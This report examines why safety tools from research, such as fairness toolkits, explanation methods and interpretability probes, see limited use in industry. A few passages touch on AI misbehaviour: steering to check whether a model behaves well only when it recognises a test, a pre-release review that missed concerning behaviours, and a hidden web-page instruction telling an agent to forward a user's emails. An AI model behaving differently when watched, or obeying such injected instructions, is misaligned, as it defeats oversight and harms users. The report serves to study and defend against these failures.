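# Why safety tools built in research go unused by industry practitioners

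## What are these tools, who are they for, and what counts as using them?

AI safety tools, broadly defined, are software, checklists and forms that help people find or reduce the harms an AI system might cause. Some measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, some show why it gave a particular output, and some read the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers have published many such tools. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) report finding 243 candidates in a late 2022 search. They kept 145 after excluding defunct projects, bare formulas, general principles and things that were not really tools.

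In this report, a *practitioner* is someone who builds, tests, manages or approves AI systems at a company, as opposed to someone who mainly publishes research. Early studies often found that practitioners had never used, or even heard of, the tools researchers showed them. That has changed somewhat. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that use has grown since 2023. So whether the tools go unused depends a good deal on which people we mean and how much they must do with a tool before we count it as use.

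### Responsible-AI tools

Berman and colleagues define a *responsible-AI tool* as an intervention that helps practitioners and others deal with ethical issues while they develop and deploy an AI system. These tools fall between broad principles ("our systems should be fair"), which are too abstract to act on, and mathematical definitions of fairness, which take expertise to apply. Four kinds are most relevant to this report.

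A *fairness toolkit* is a software library that measures, and tries to reduce, differences in how a model treats groups. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are well-known examples. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 42 of every 100 from another. One common measure, disparate impact, divides the lower approval rate by the higher one, which gives 0.7. Another, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would have repaid, and on that measure the model may show no gap. The toolkit can compute both, but the user has to know which one fits the case.

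An *explanation method* scores how much each input contributed to one model output. LIME varies the input slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP takes the difference between this output and the model's average output and divides it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. Either method can show a data scientist, for instance, that a short credit history contributed more than income to a loan application being declined.

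A *checklist* lists questions or steps for a team to work through at fixed points in a project. A team building a voice assistant might have to confirm before launch that it has tested the product on speakers with a range of accents. A *documentation form* is a template for recording what a team knows about a dataset (a datasheet) or a model (a model card). An engineer who inherits a dataset from another team can check its datasheet to see where the data came from, and may conclude that it does not suit the new purpose.

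Companies as well as universities build these tools. Of the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues examined closely, 15 came from industry and six from academia, though the sample was chosen for variety and can't be used to estimate industry's share of the field. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 both came out of large technology companies, and the gap between a tool's makers and its potential users can exist within a single company.

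### Interpretability-based tools

*Interpretability* is the study of what a model computes internally and why it behaves as it does, rather than of its outputs alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research aimed at safety. This research starts from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Researchers first used probes to detect properties such as sentence length or grammatical category. An AI company might use one to flag requests with harmful intent while the model is still processing them. Barez and colleagues urge care in interpreting a successful probe, since activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

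A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, which people can then try to interpret. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't require the researcher to name a property in advance. If a model does something odd in a test, the researcher can look at which features were active at that moment and get a hint of why. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

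*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. For example, a tester who suspects that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test can suppress the activations associated with that recognition and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

The term "interpretability" can mislead newcomers because Deng and colleagues, like many of the studies they review, also apply it to SHAP and LIME. In practice, these tools differ from probes, SAEs and steering methods in the access they require. LIME only needs to query the model repeatedly. Probes, SAEs and steering methods need the model's activations, so someone who has the model itself must run them. A product team can run a probe on a model with public weights that it has downloaded, but normally not on a model it rents over the internet.

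### Who the tools are for

Two settings recur in the evidence. A *product team* builds AI into something a company sells or uses, such as a lending system, a hospital scheduler or a search page. An *AI developer* is a company that trains its own large general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. One company can have both, as Google does, so the terms distinguish kinds of work as much as employers.

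On a product team, product engineers and data scientists would run a fairness toolkit or an explanation method. Product managers set priorities and often approve the launch. Checklists are partly for them, and Deng and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to fit their own workflow. Compliance staff want documentation they can show to a regulator or a customer. At an AI developer, the likely users of probes and SAEs are alignment teams, who test whether a model behaves as the company intends. Executives approve the release but in most cases will never run a tool themselves.

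That last gap exists in both settings. Berman and colleagues point out that a tool's intended user may be neither the team leader nor the main decision-maker. A data scientist can find a problem but have no power to delay the work because of it.

### From a trained model to a deployment decision

A *deployment decision* is the choice of whether, when and with what safeguards to release a model or use it inside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as release only, whether as a model, an application or a service. In that paper, justifying the decision means documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead in light of the risk evaluation. The definition should also include internal use, because a model with access to a company's own systems can do damage before any customer has seen it.

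A product team frames a problem, gathers data, trains or picks a model, tests it, launches it and watches how it does. A tool could help at any of these stages, but nine of the 27 that Berman and colleagues examined were for testing, when the team has already settled what the model is for. Only two were for framing the problem.

The process at an AI developer has more steps. Anthropic described an example in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The company saved snapshots of the model during training and tested several of them. Early signs of unusual ability worried staff enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour internal alignment review before allowing wide internal use of an early version. Internal use began on February 24. Company staff and outside testers,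 including some from government bodies, assessed the dangers. Subject specialists wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the material went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who rules on what the results mean for the company's overall assessment of risk.

Anthropic then released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without help. The company's scaling policy did not require this restriction, according to a footnote. This suggests that evidence can change a decision even when no rule obliges people to act on it.

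On paper, senior leaders have authority over safeguards and deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk report is adequate and decide the deployment plans that follow from it. The board and a separate oversight trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group works from two written reports, one of them on safeguards. This arrangement may not last, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a new version of the framework. At Amazon, according to the framework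 text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review a report on safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision.

In each of these companies the people who decide work largely from documents that other people have written. A finding from a probe or an SAE therefore has to survive a summary before it can count. It could enter the path at several places:

- **During training**, when alignment staff examine snapshots and there is still time to change the model.
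- **Before wide internal use.** *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the alignment chapter of the Mythos Preview card, has interpretability staff working on the 24-hour review alongside alignment and security staff. The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only in monitored use afterwards.
- **In the written risk assessment**, as evidence for or against the claim that the model is safe enough.
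- **In the released product**, as a safeguard. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release in June 2026, it did so with new classifiers that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and block them or pass them to another model. A probe could do that kind of job.

### Five levels of use

"Adopted" can mean almost anything between a download and a cancelled launch. It is easier to keep track of the evidence with five levels.

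| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Available | Someone has published the tool and practitioners can get it | A paper, a download page |
| 2. Tried | A practitioner has run it at least once on real work | Interviews, surveys |
| 3. Run routinely | A team runs it on every model version or at fixed points | Test scripts, launch procedures |
| 4. Read by a decider | Someone with power over the release has looked at the result | Review documents, minutes |
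| 5. Changes a decision | That person chooses differently because of the result | A credible account of what would have happened otherwise |

Level 5 is *decision use*. The levels don't always build on one another, since an executive may read a one-off analysis that nobody runs again. Evidence is also harder to get at some levels than at others. Public counts of users hardly exist, so Berman and colleagues had to use proxies such as citations and copies of the code.

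They distinguish *usability*, how easily people can work with a tool, from *effectiveness*, whether using it in a given setting produces the intended outcome. Good usability helps a tool get as far as level 3. Effectiveness requires slightly more than level 5, because a decision can change without anyone being better off.

In an invented example, a university group puts a fairness toolkit called Tilt online. A data scientist at a lender downloads it and tries it on the loan model one afternoon. An engineer then adds it to the scripts that test each new version, and Tilt runs every night and writes its results to a log file. The lender can truthfully say in a survey that it has adopted a fairness toolkit. But Tilt is in use only at level 3, not at level 4, because the product manager who approves launches works from a two-page summary of accuracy, speed and cost, and nobody has ever copied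 a Tilt result into it.

Now a compliance officer adds the approval ratio to the summary. Tilt is at level 4 if the manager reads "0.7", has no agreed figure to compare it with, and launches on schedule. It reaches level 5 if the manager sees 0.7 and either delays the launch for two weeks while the team retrains the model, or launches on condition that a person reviews every declined application.

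Good results are harder to classify. If the ratio comes out at 0.98 and the manager launches, Tilt has changed nothing, but the check may have been worth doing if 0.7 would have stopped the launch. From outside, this looks the same as a ritual in which no number would have stopped the launch. Telling them apart requires either a bad result and a record of how people responded, or a rule, written beforehand, for how they would respond.

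A probe that blocks requests inside a product raises a different problem, because no person reads each result. The decision was made earlier, by whoever agreed to release the model on condition that the probe was running.

### Whom the studies cover

Most research on tool use concerns product teams, mainly their work with fairness toolkits, explanation methods, checklists and documentation. Deng and colleagues report that most of the 161 studies they reviewed, which run to August 2025, deal with predictive or traditional machine learning, such as models that score loans or rank lists. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers still need to study. The studies also focus more on engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers than on executives, legal teams and compliance staff, who are most likely to matter at levels 4 and 5. The reviewers consider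 it unclear whether the findings on expertise, documentation and organisational pressure apply to companies that train general-purpose models.

An alignment team at an AI developer has access to the model's activations and may work near the people who invented the method, so some obstacles that a bank's data scientist faces should hardly arise. But the team may find results harder to check, because a general-purpose model has no single task like loan approval to check them against.

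Outsiders have had little chance to see how AI developers use interpretability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through external interfaces. Chief executives of some developers have recently committed to hosting assessors with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. For now, most of the evidence comes from the companies' own system cards and policies.

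## How often are the tools used, and how do we know?

No reliable figure exists for the share of product teams that use responsible-AI tools. The evidence consists of many interviews, fewer surveys, some counts from public code and one comparison of research papers with finished products. It shows that the tools get some use, but it is much harder to establish how common that use is or how often it changes a decision.

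### What the review of 161 studies found

The largest source is the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed industry practitioners. They started from 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in computer-science databases and in broader ones such as PubMed, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. The search covered publications from 2018 to August 2025, and the earliest studies they found date from 2019.

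They left out papers that only built or tested a tool. They also left out companies' own case studies if nobody had studied the people involved, so a 2023 paper about fairness work at LinkedIn didn't qualify. The remaining evidence is mostly practitioners' descriptions of their own work.

In the older studies, researchers often had to bring the tool with them, and participants tried it or commented on it during the session. Participants knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners who already audit products with these toolkits and adapt them to their own workflow. Some also customise SHAP and LIME to show the features their stakeholders care about.

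Fairness testing used to depend on a motivated individual or follow a public embarrassment, and in one early study developers found biases "by happenstance". Participants in more recent research describe in-house procedures, and for some of them good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

However, the claim about toolkits rests on far fewer than 161 studies. In their discussion of toolkits, the reviewers cite five studies for the early period and five for the later one, and the four toolkits they name all come from Google, IBM or Microsoft. Berman and colleagues kept 145 tools from their 2022 search, and the reviewers give no reason to think the typical one has gained users.

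### Why the studies can't give an adoption rate

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (27 participants on average), 28 used surveys (about 200 respondents on average), and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their ordinary work, and only two used controlled experiments.

Interviews are a good way to learn why someone dropped a tool, but researchers choose interviewees for what they know, not to represent an industry. The kind of person they choose has also changed. One of the early studies, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), observed practitioners who were new to the toolkits. The reviewers cite later studies as evidence of rising use, but one of these is about specialists in AI fairness and another is about AI ethics auditing, and people in those jobs would be expected to use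 fairness toolkits.

Estimates of toolkit use can depend heavily on who is interviewed, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people build models at a group of companies, and 50 of them are fairness specialists. If 80% of the specialists and 10% of everyone else use a toolkit, there are 135 users, or 13.5%. A researcher who interviews ordinary data scientists in 2021 will find that about 10% use a toolkit. Another who interviews specialists in 2024 will find 80%, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. If specialists have meanwhile doubled to 100 of the 1,000, true use has risen from 13.5% to 17%, but someone comparing the two studies would see a rise from 10% to 80%.

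The number of studies has also grown. About two thirds of them (107) date from 2023 or later, so researchers have had more chances to find someone who uses the tools.

To measure the rate of use, researchers would have to define use in advance and ask random samples of the same population the same question in different years. The review contains a few partial substitutes. Marie Oldfield compared a 2024 survey with a 2019 study and found that more respondents considered fairness an important concern, but acknowledged that the samples and designs differed. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided the sampling problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed a shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which is a change in attitudes rather than tool use.

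One survey behind the claim of rising use is reported in *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024), which Deng and colleagues cite for the statement that fairness testing has become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employer supports it. Voria and colleagues surveyed 181 people in September 2024 through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. The title of their screening survey mentioned fairness toolkits, and they favoured people who already knew such toolkits, so their sample can't show how many practitioners use them.

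The researchers wanted to know what predicts toolkit use, which they measured with a single question about frequency. Habit was the strongest predictor, but this is close to circular, since it means that people who described their use of toolkits as automatic also reported using them more often. Employer support had no significant effect in their model, which fits poorly with the reviewers' remark about supportive organisations.

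The studies are also mostly Western. Only nine papers had any participants from Asia. The review is inconsistent about how many papers had participants from the United States, giving about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. That might incline them to see progress, but they also report that people misuse the tools and that, in more than 120 studies, companies rank this work below building and launching AI systems.

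Use has probably still grown, though nobody knows by how much. The selection effect is partly a sign of this growth, since a researcher in 2019 would have had trouble finding many fairness specialists to interview.

### What public code can add

Data from public code doesn't rely on self-reports. When the 2022 toolkit study came out, AI Fairness 360 had 1,600 stars and 514 forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Fairlearn had 1,200 stars and 280 forks. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy. These counts don't show how many companies use the toolkits, because students and researchers also star and fork them, and a company can install a toolkit without doing either.

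Maintenance records are a little more informative. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 fairness tools on GitHub and found that, as of 2024, only 32% had had their code changed within the past year. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of such projects become inactive within three years. Projects with ties to industry or other non-academic organisations had the most engagement and the steadiest maintenance. This is consistent with a few corporate toolkits having real users and many other tools having few.

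A tool with no recent public updates may still be in use, because a small, finished library may need no changes for a year and a company can maintain a private copy. Still, a product team choosing among those 62 tools would have good reason to avoid the roughly 42 that seem unmaintained.

Mim and colleagues also searched GitHub for code that loads one of the well-known toolkits. Some results were software that incorporated the toolkit, but others were demonstrations and tutorials, so counting every result would overstate use at work.

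### How researchers test the tools

A tool can have users and still do no good, and researchers have seldom checked whether the tools help. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications covering 27 tools and found that most evaluations were about usability. Nine publications used workshops and seven used worked examples. Participants often worked alone, on public data such as records from the 1994 US census.

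In one study that came closer to a real decision, the researchers told participants that they were their team's decision-maker and gave them a colleague's analysis to review. But the participants had no manager to persuade or launch to delay.

Only four of the 37 publications directly discuss effectiveness. Two studied workshop guides, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops. The other two comment on effectiveness but don't test it. Berman and colleagues tried to choose widely adopted tools, yet they found signs of industry adoption for only eight of the 27 and no evidence of any use for seven.

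In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied a looser test to a larger set of 226 tools, checking whether the creators had validated them in any way, for usability or effectiveness, before publishing. The creators had done so for 82 tools, or 36.3%. (The paper gives the remainder as 151, but it should be 144.) A hypothetical case study or a test of the code counted as validation, as did a pilot in a real organisation. Some creators may have tested their tools without reporting it, but a team that wants published evidence that a tool works will find none for most of the set.

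Of the 82 validated tools, 78% address the work of developers and only 18.3% address the work of organisational leaders, who are more likely to decide on a release. Fewer than a quarter cover deployment.

The shortage of effectiveness tests may itself hold back adoption. In the survey by Voria and colleagues, the best predictor of someone's intention to use a toolkit was the belief that it would help them do their job. Ease of use had no significant effect, yet researchers mostly test that and rarely test whether the toolkits help. The respondents tended to know the toolkits already, so the finding may not hold for beginners, who may well give up if they can't get a toolkit to run.

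### What finished products contain

Another approach is to look at what companies ship rather than rely on interviews. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) does this for the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. It compares 59 academic papers with 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as of April 2026, and sorts the protective mechanisms found into five kinds.

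| Mechanism | How it works | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user sets limits, such as which folders the agent may open | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent asks before it takes a sensitive step | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Data or tools carry a label that limits what the agent may do with them | 8 | 0 |
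| Intent anchoring | An AI model checks each step against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Trust labelling is the clearest case of research going unused, with eight papers and no adoption. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. The system marks the page as untrusted, and any text the agent takes from it keeps that mark. When the agent is about to send an email, the system traces the instruction to an untrusted source and blocks the email.

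The idea does well in tests. One of the eight designs, Fides, blocked every such attack in its evaluation. Another, CaMeL, achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks its creators tried.

Wang and colleagues doubt that the effort of labelling explains the lack of adoption, because versions that require less effort haven't been adopted either. They suggest that the labels don't match how people think about their data. A simpler possible explanation is that companies had little time to adopt the idea. The oldest of the eight papers dates from September 2024, which gave them at most about 19 months.

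The zero also depends on Wang and colleagues' decision to count only mechanisms in which a person takes part. This excluded the data labels inside Salesforce's agent platform, which users never see. Wang and colleagues worked from public documents and may have missed other hidden checks.

Similar numbers of papers and products don't mean that companies took up the research, either. Policy specification appears in 13 papers and 14 products, but often in different forms. Some products let ordinary users write rules in plain language, which none of the 13 papers proposes. Four papers propose rules that change while the agent works, but no product has them.

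The paper argues that people must stay involved in agent security, a subject not closely related to fairness toolkits or probes. Its method is still worth copying, because a list of what products contain doesn't depend on who agreed to an interview.

### Which levels of use the evidence reaches

The five levels from the previous section help to show how far each kind of evidence goes.

| Evidence | Highest level it can usually support | Why it stops there |
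|---|---|---|
| Stars, forks and code changes | 1 (available) | Use inside companies leaves few public traces |
| Tests with recruited participants | 1, occasionally 2 (tried) | Most participants work on a task that the researcher has set |
| Surveys | 2, sometimes 3 (run routinely) | Respondents report their own use, and "often" can mean many things |
| Comparisons of products | 3 | The mechanism is in the product, but the reasons for including it are not public |
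| Interviews | 3, sometimes 4 (read by a decider) | Participants can describe who sees a result, but rarely what would have happened without it |

Existing studies mostly can't show level 5, decision use. The closest evidence in the review by Deng and colleagues comes from a group of studies, mainly from 2024 and 2025, that describe companies setting risk thresholds an AI system must meet before deployment. Such a study would show decision use if it recorded a system failing a threshold and what the company did next. Deng and colleagues worry about "symbolic compliance", in which a company adds committees and paperwork but makes decisions as before.

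To settle the question, researchers would have to follow launches from the inside or compare similar launches with and without the tool. The 161 studies include only three contextual inquiries and two controlled experiments, so little of this work has been done.

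## What do practitioners need that the tools do not provide?

Practitioners who look for a tool often find one that solves a different problem from theirs. Researchers have interviewed them about their needs since 2019, at first for products such as search engines and image captioners, and more recently for products built on language models. Each study has its own categories, but the needs fall into four groups.

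| Mismatch | What the tool offers | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stage | A correction for a model that the team has already trained | Help deciding what data to collect and which groups to check |
| Wrong domain | A measure designed for loans or hiring, or a general test of chat | A measure that suits essay scoring, image search or a workplace assistant |
| Wrong unit | A score for one model | Evidence about the whole product as people use it |
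| No next step | A score | The cause of a bad score, and a rule for what to do about it |

### Wrong stage of development

The founding study is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then ran an anonymous survey that drew 267 usable responses. In the main interviews, they asked people to recall a time when their team had found a fairness problem, and to imagine returning to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question. This let people say what they wanted to know even if they thought no software could tell them.

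Most fairness research at the time treated the training data as fixed and looked for algorithms to correct the model. Many of the interviewees said their teams looked to the data first. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common strategy. That group was only about 56 people, but their answers agree with the interviews.

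One interviewee was an engineer working on software that scores student essays. To score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of essays by African American students who had earned high marks, and the company's data contained very few. The company couldn't gather thousands more essays and keep the best ones, because it would have to pay people to score them all first. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from and which essays were worth the cost of scoring. An algorithm that corrects the model might give more weight to the few high-scoring essays, but it can't supply new ones.

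Teams also wanted help even earlier, when deciding what to look for. A fairness toolkit can compare groups only after someone has chosen them. One technical director said that people tend to start with ethnicity and gender, whereas for essay scoring the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. Customers of an image-captioning team complained that its product recognised celebrities from some countries but not others. A developer said that nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like, so nobody could choose the right pictures to add. About half of the survey respondents (51%) said that often finding serious problems only after release described their team very accurately.

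*Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee, 2021) describes how Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six prominent toolkits with what practitioners wanted, using a focus group, semi-structured interviews and an anonymous survey of people working in data science and machine learning. Thirunahari's slide summary of the paper, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, lists the gaps they found: the toolkits covered only part of the model-building process, gave little information about possible fixes, and were hard to adapt to a particular use or fit into a team's existing code.

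The list of gaps also includes the need to "translate" results for people without technical training. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle* (2022), argues more generally that many open-source toolkits address a narrow technical problem, while practitioners need guidance from designing a system through to monitoring it after launch.

### Wrong domain

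Several teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had searched the research literature for fairness measures, but often found none that suited their product. Much of that literature was about *allocative harms*, in which a system unfairly distributes something limited, such as loans or jobs. Search engines, chatbots and image captioners are more likely to cause *representational harms*, in which a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. A measure such as a ratio of approval rates cannot be applied to a picture caption. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* points out that IBM limits AI Fairness 360 to problems of allocation or risk assessment.

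The domain also determines what data a team may have. Most methods for measuring unfairness require each person's sex or race, but companies that sell software to American schools typically can't collect this information about students. Of the survey respondents whom Holstein and colleagues asked, 70% said tools that work without such individual data would be at least very useful. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Users’ Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, found the same obstacle in other interview studies. They also tested six tools that require no programming. Some were prototypes that ran on only one public dataset. FairSight, for instance, accepted only a well-known set of German credit records, so a product team couldn't have loaded its own data.

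Researchers have since published many datasets, benchmarks and other instruments for measuring representational harms in language models. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues investigated whether practitioners could use them. Between June and August 2024, they interviewed 12 people whose jobs included testing language-model systems for such harms. Most were researchers, scientists or engineers at large technology companies and AI startups. This group should have found the instruments easier to use than most people would.

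All 12 participants had rejected public instruments as not specific enough, and five said they had been unable to use any. No more than one or two participants used any given instrument. One participant's team wrote its own tests because its system was for the workplace and the available tests covered ordinary chat. Another participant doubted that a general list of racial stereotypes would match what a very specific product might produce.

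According to *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, designers make responsible-AI resources general so that they will suit many products, but the resources can then lack the detail that any one team needs.

Some of the instruments had faults that would have mattered in any domain. One participant examined a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that was meant to reveal gender bias in systems for detecting hate speech. Many of the samples contained words related to gender but had nothing to do with gender bias. Other participants found mislabelled examples in public benchmarks. Half of the participants were uncomfortable with using any public dataset or benchmark, because a model might have seen the test data during training and could then score well without behaving well. Private test data avoids that problem, but outsiders can't check it, and each company has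 to pay for its own.

### Wrong unit: the model instead of the product

By 2019, some teams had found that the best fix for a model's error lay outside the model. One team's image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" in the system's output with "healthcare professional". The captions became less informative, but the system no longer made the offensive mistake. A test of the model alone would have found the same bias before and after the change.

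A change that improves the score for one part of a product can also make users like the product less. A web-search team that Holstein and colleagues interviewed found that searching for images of a "CEO" returned mostly white men, and experimented with ways to change this. In user studies, many people objected to the company "manipulating" the results, because they expected search to show them the world as it is. The change would have improved the score on a measure of variety in the results, but the team couldn't have used that score to decide whether to respect the objection or override it.

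Products built on language models have made this mismatch more common, because many companies now build on a model they didn't train. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, held between February and May 2025, about how they evaluate such products. The participants included engineers, data scientists, designers and researchers at organisations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. Most used models over the internet and built a product around them, with written instructions (a *prompt*), a search step that fetches relevant documents, and an interface.

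Some of these teams looked at public benchmarks when choosing a model, but none reported running the large standard suites on the finished product. One participant described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for the team's purposes. The complaint seems partly fair. A benchmark of exam questions can help a team narrow down its choice of models, but it can't show whether a medical transcription product will reverse a diagnosis by dropping a word.

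The people who build a product may also misjudge what counts as a failure. A participant who worked on voice control for cars described sessions in which users thought aloud. Sometimes the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done what they wanted. The team learned this only by watching someone use the product.

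The same mismatch could affect interpretability-based tools. A probe reads the activations of one model, but practitioners may be deciding whether to deploy a product that also includes filters, instructions and access to other software.

### No next step after the result

Even when a team tests the right product, it may be unable to turn the results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the *results-actionability gap*, and it affected 17 of their 19 participants.

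The clearest case comes from a participant who handled AI governance at a company that makes case-management software. The team had agreed to measure *groundedness*, meaning whether the system's answers were supported by the documents customers had supplied. They chose it largely because the product managers could understand it and objected to it less than to the alternatives. The participant then asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5. The best answer was that they would monitor for trends. The participant also asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, and nobody replied.

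The team lacked two things, and a better tool could fully supply only one of them. The first was an explanation of what was causing the errors. Suppose an assistant answers 200 test questions and 100 of the answers make claims that the documents don't support. The search step may have fetched the wrong documents, or the model may have failed to use the right ones. To find out, the team can manually give the model the correct document for each question. If the number of unsupported answers drops from 100 to 20, most of the errors come from the search step. If it stays near 100, the team should look at the model or the prompt. A score of 0.5 alone doesn't show which part failed, but a tool could build in this comparison.

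Some results are hard to trace to a cause. One team asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronising, which the developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the replies or the course of the conversation. Another participant described failures caused by a combination of about six components rather than by any single one.

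Practitioners also lacked a threshold for acting on a score. A participant in the study by Harvey and colleagues described running an instrument, getting a number and then having to decide when that number would become a problem. Harvey and colleagues suggest that designers publish the scores their instruments give on known datasets, along with guidance on what a low or high score means. This would help a team tell whether a score of 0.5 is unusual, but the company would still have to decide whether that score is acceptable in a product that gives legal advice. Without such a decision, managers may read the score but are unlikely to act on it.

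Test results can also come in a form that doesn't help practitioners decide whether to release a system. One of Harvey and colleagues' participants worked at a startup that wanted a short list of test cases that a system had to pass before release, as is common in software engineering. Public benchmarks are usually large and produce an average. If a system passes 96% of 3,000 items, it has failed 120, and the average doesn't show whether any of those failures should stop the launch. The participant wanted to know which 30 cases should never fail, and it was unclear how to derive that list from the benchmark.

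Practitioners may never run a tool if they don't know what they could do about the results. Several of Harvey and colleagues' participants gave low priority to measuring harms that they saw no clear way to reduce. That is reasonable when time is limited, but the company then lacks evidence of how common those harms are, which it would need to justify looking for a remedy.

Van der Maden and colleagues present the gap as a new finding and attribute it largely to the nature of language models. They argue that developers expect a low score to show which part needs fixing, as in traditional machine learning, and that language-model products don't meet this expectation. Older evidence suggests the expectation was already too optimistic. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues reported that teams struggled to find the causes of fairness problems and wasted time on dead ends. Of the respondents whose teams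 had tried to fix such a problem, 54% said help in comparing strategies would be at least very useful. Language models have probably made this old problem worse, since a product now has more adjustable parts and the team often can't retrain the most important one, the model.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams plan evaluation from the start, record what they learn from each test, and change one thing at a time. They drew these strategies from teams that seemed to manage better, but haven't tested them. Changing one thing at a time is sensible when a single component is at fault, but it may miss a failure that arises only when several components interact, which one of their participants described.

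### Would practitioners use what they ask for?

People often say they want things they would never use. It's easy to tell an interviewer that a tool would be helpful, but a real tool takes time to learn and competes with other work. This is a serious objection to studies of needs, especially the survey by Holstein and colleagues. The paper reports ratings for 14 kinds of support, from help with choosing test data to tools that predict side effects. Between 52% and 71% of the people asked said each would be at least very useful. Respondents didn't have to choose between the proposals or give up anything to get them, so the ratings are little help in predicting which ones a busy team would adopt.

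Teams' past work is better evidence. A data scientist who worked on automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that the team had built a tool, called the "SETHtimator", to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses so that the team could check the hiring model for bias. The tool was buggy, and the team decided not to use it. The team needed such a tool enough to spend time building one, but having it didn't guarantee that they would use it. The data scientist still thought that an automatic version with a trusted source of data would be very useful, but the interview doesn't show whether the team would have used it.

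Harvey and colleagues come closer to answering the objection, because their participants described particular instruments they had considered and rejected. Participants said they cared about reliability, meaning that an instrument gives similar results when people use it in similar ways. Researchers have documented many unreliable instruments, yet no participant reported rejecting an instrument for being unreliable. They had usually ruled it out already because it measured the wrong thing or didn't fit their product.

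The interviewers had a list of seven desirable qualities, based partly on their own experience, and prompted participants about problems with each. That makes it less surprising that participants' concerns closely matched the list. Obstacles such as security rules, data licences and lack of time weren't on it, but they could keep a team from using even an instrument that had all seven qualities. The researchers got only one interview from cold emails to 73 practitioners, and they warn that people who had run into trouble were probably more likely to take part.

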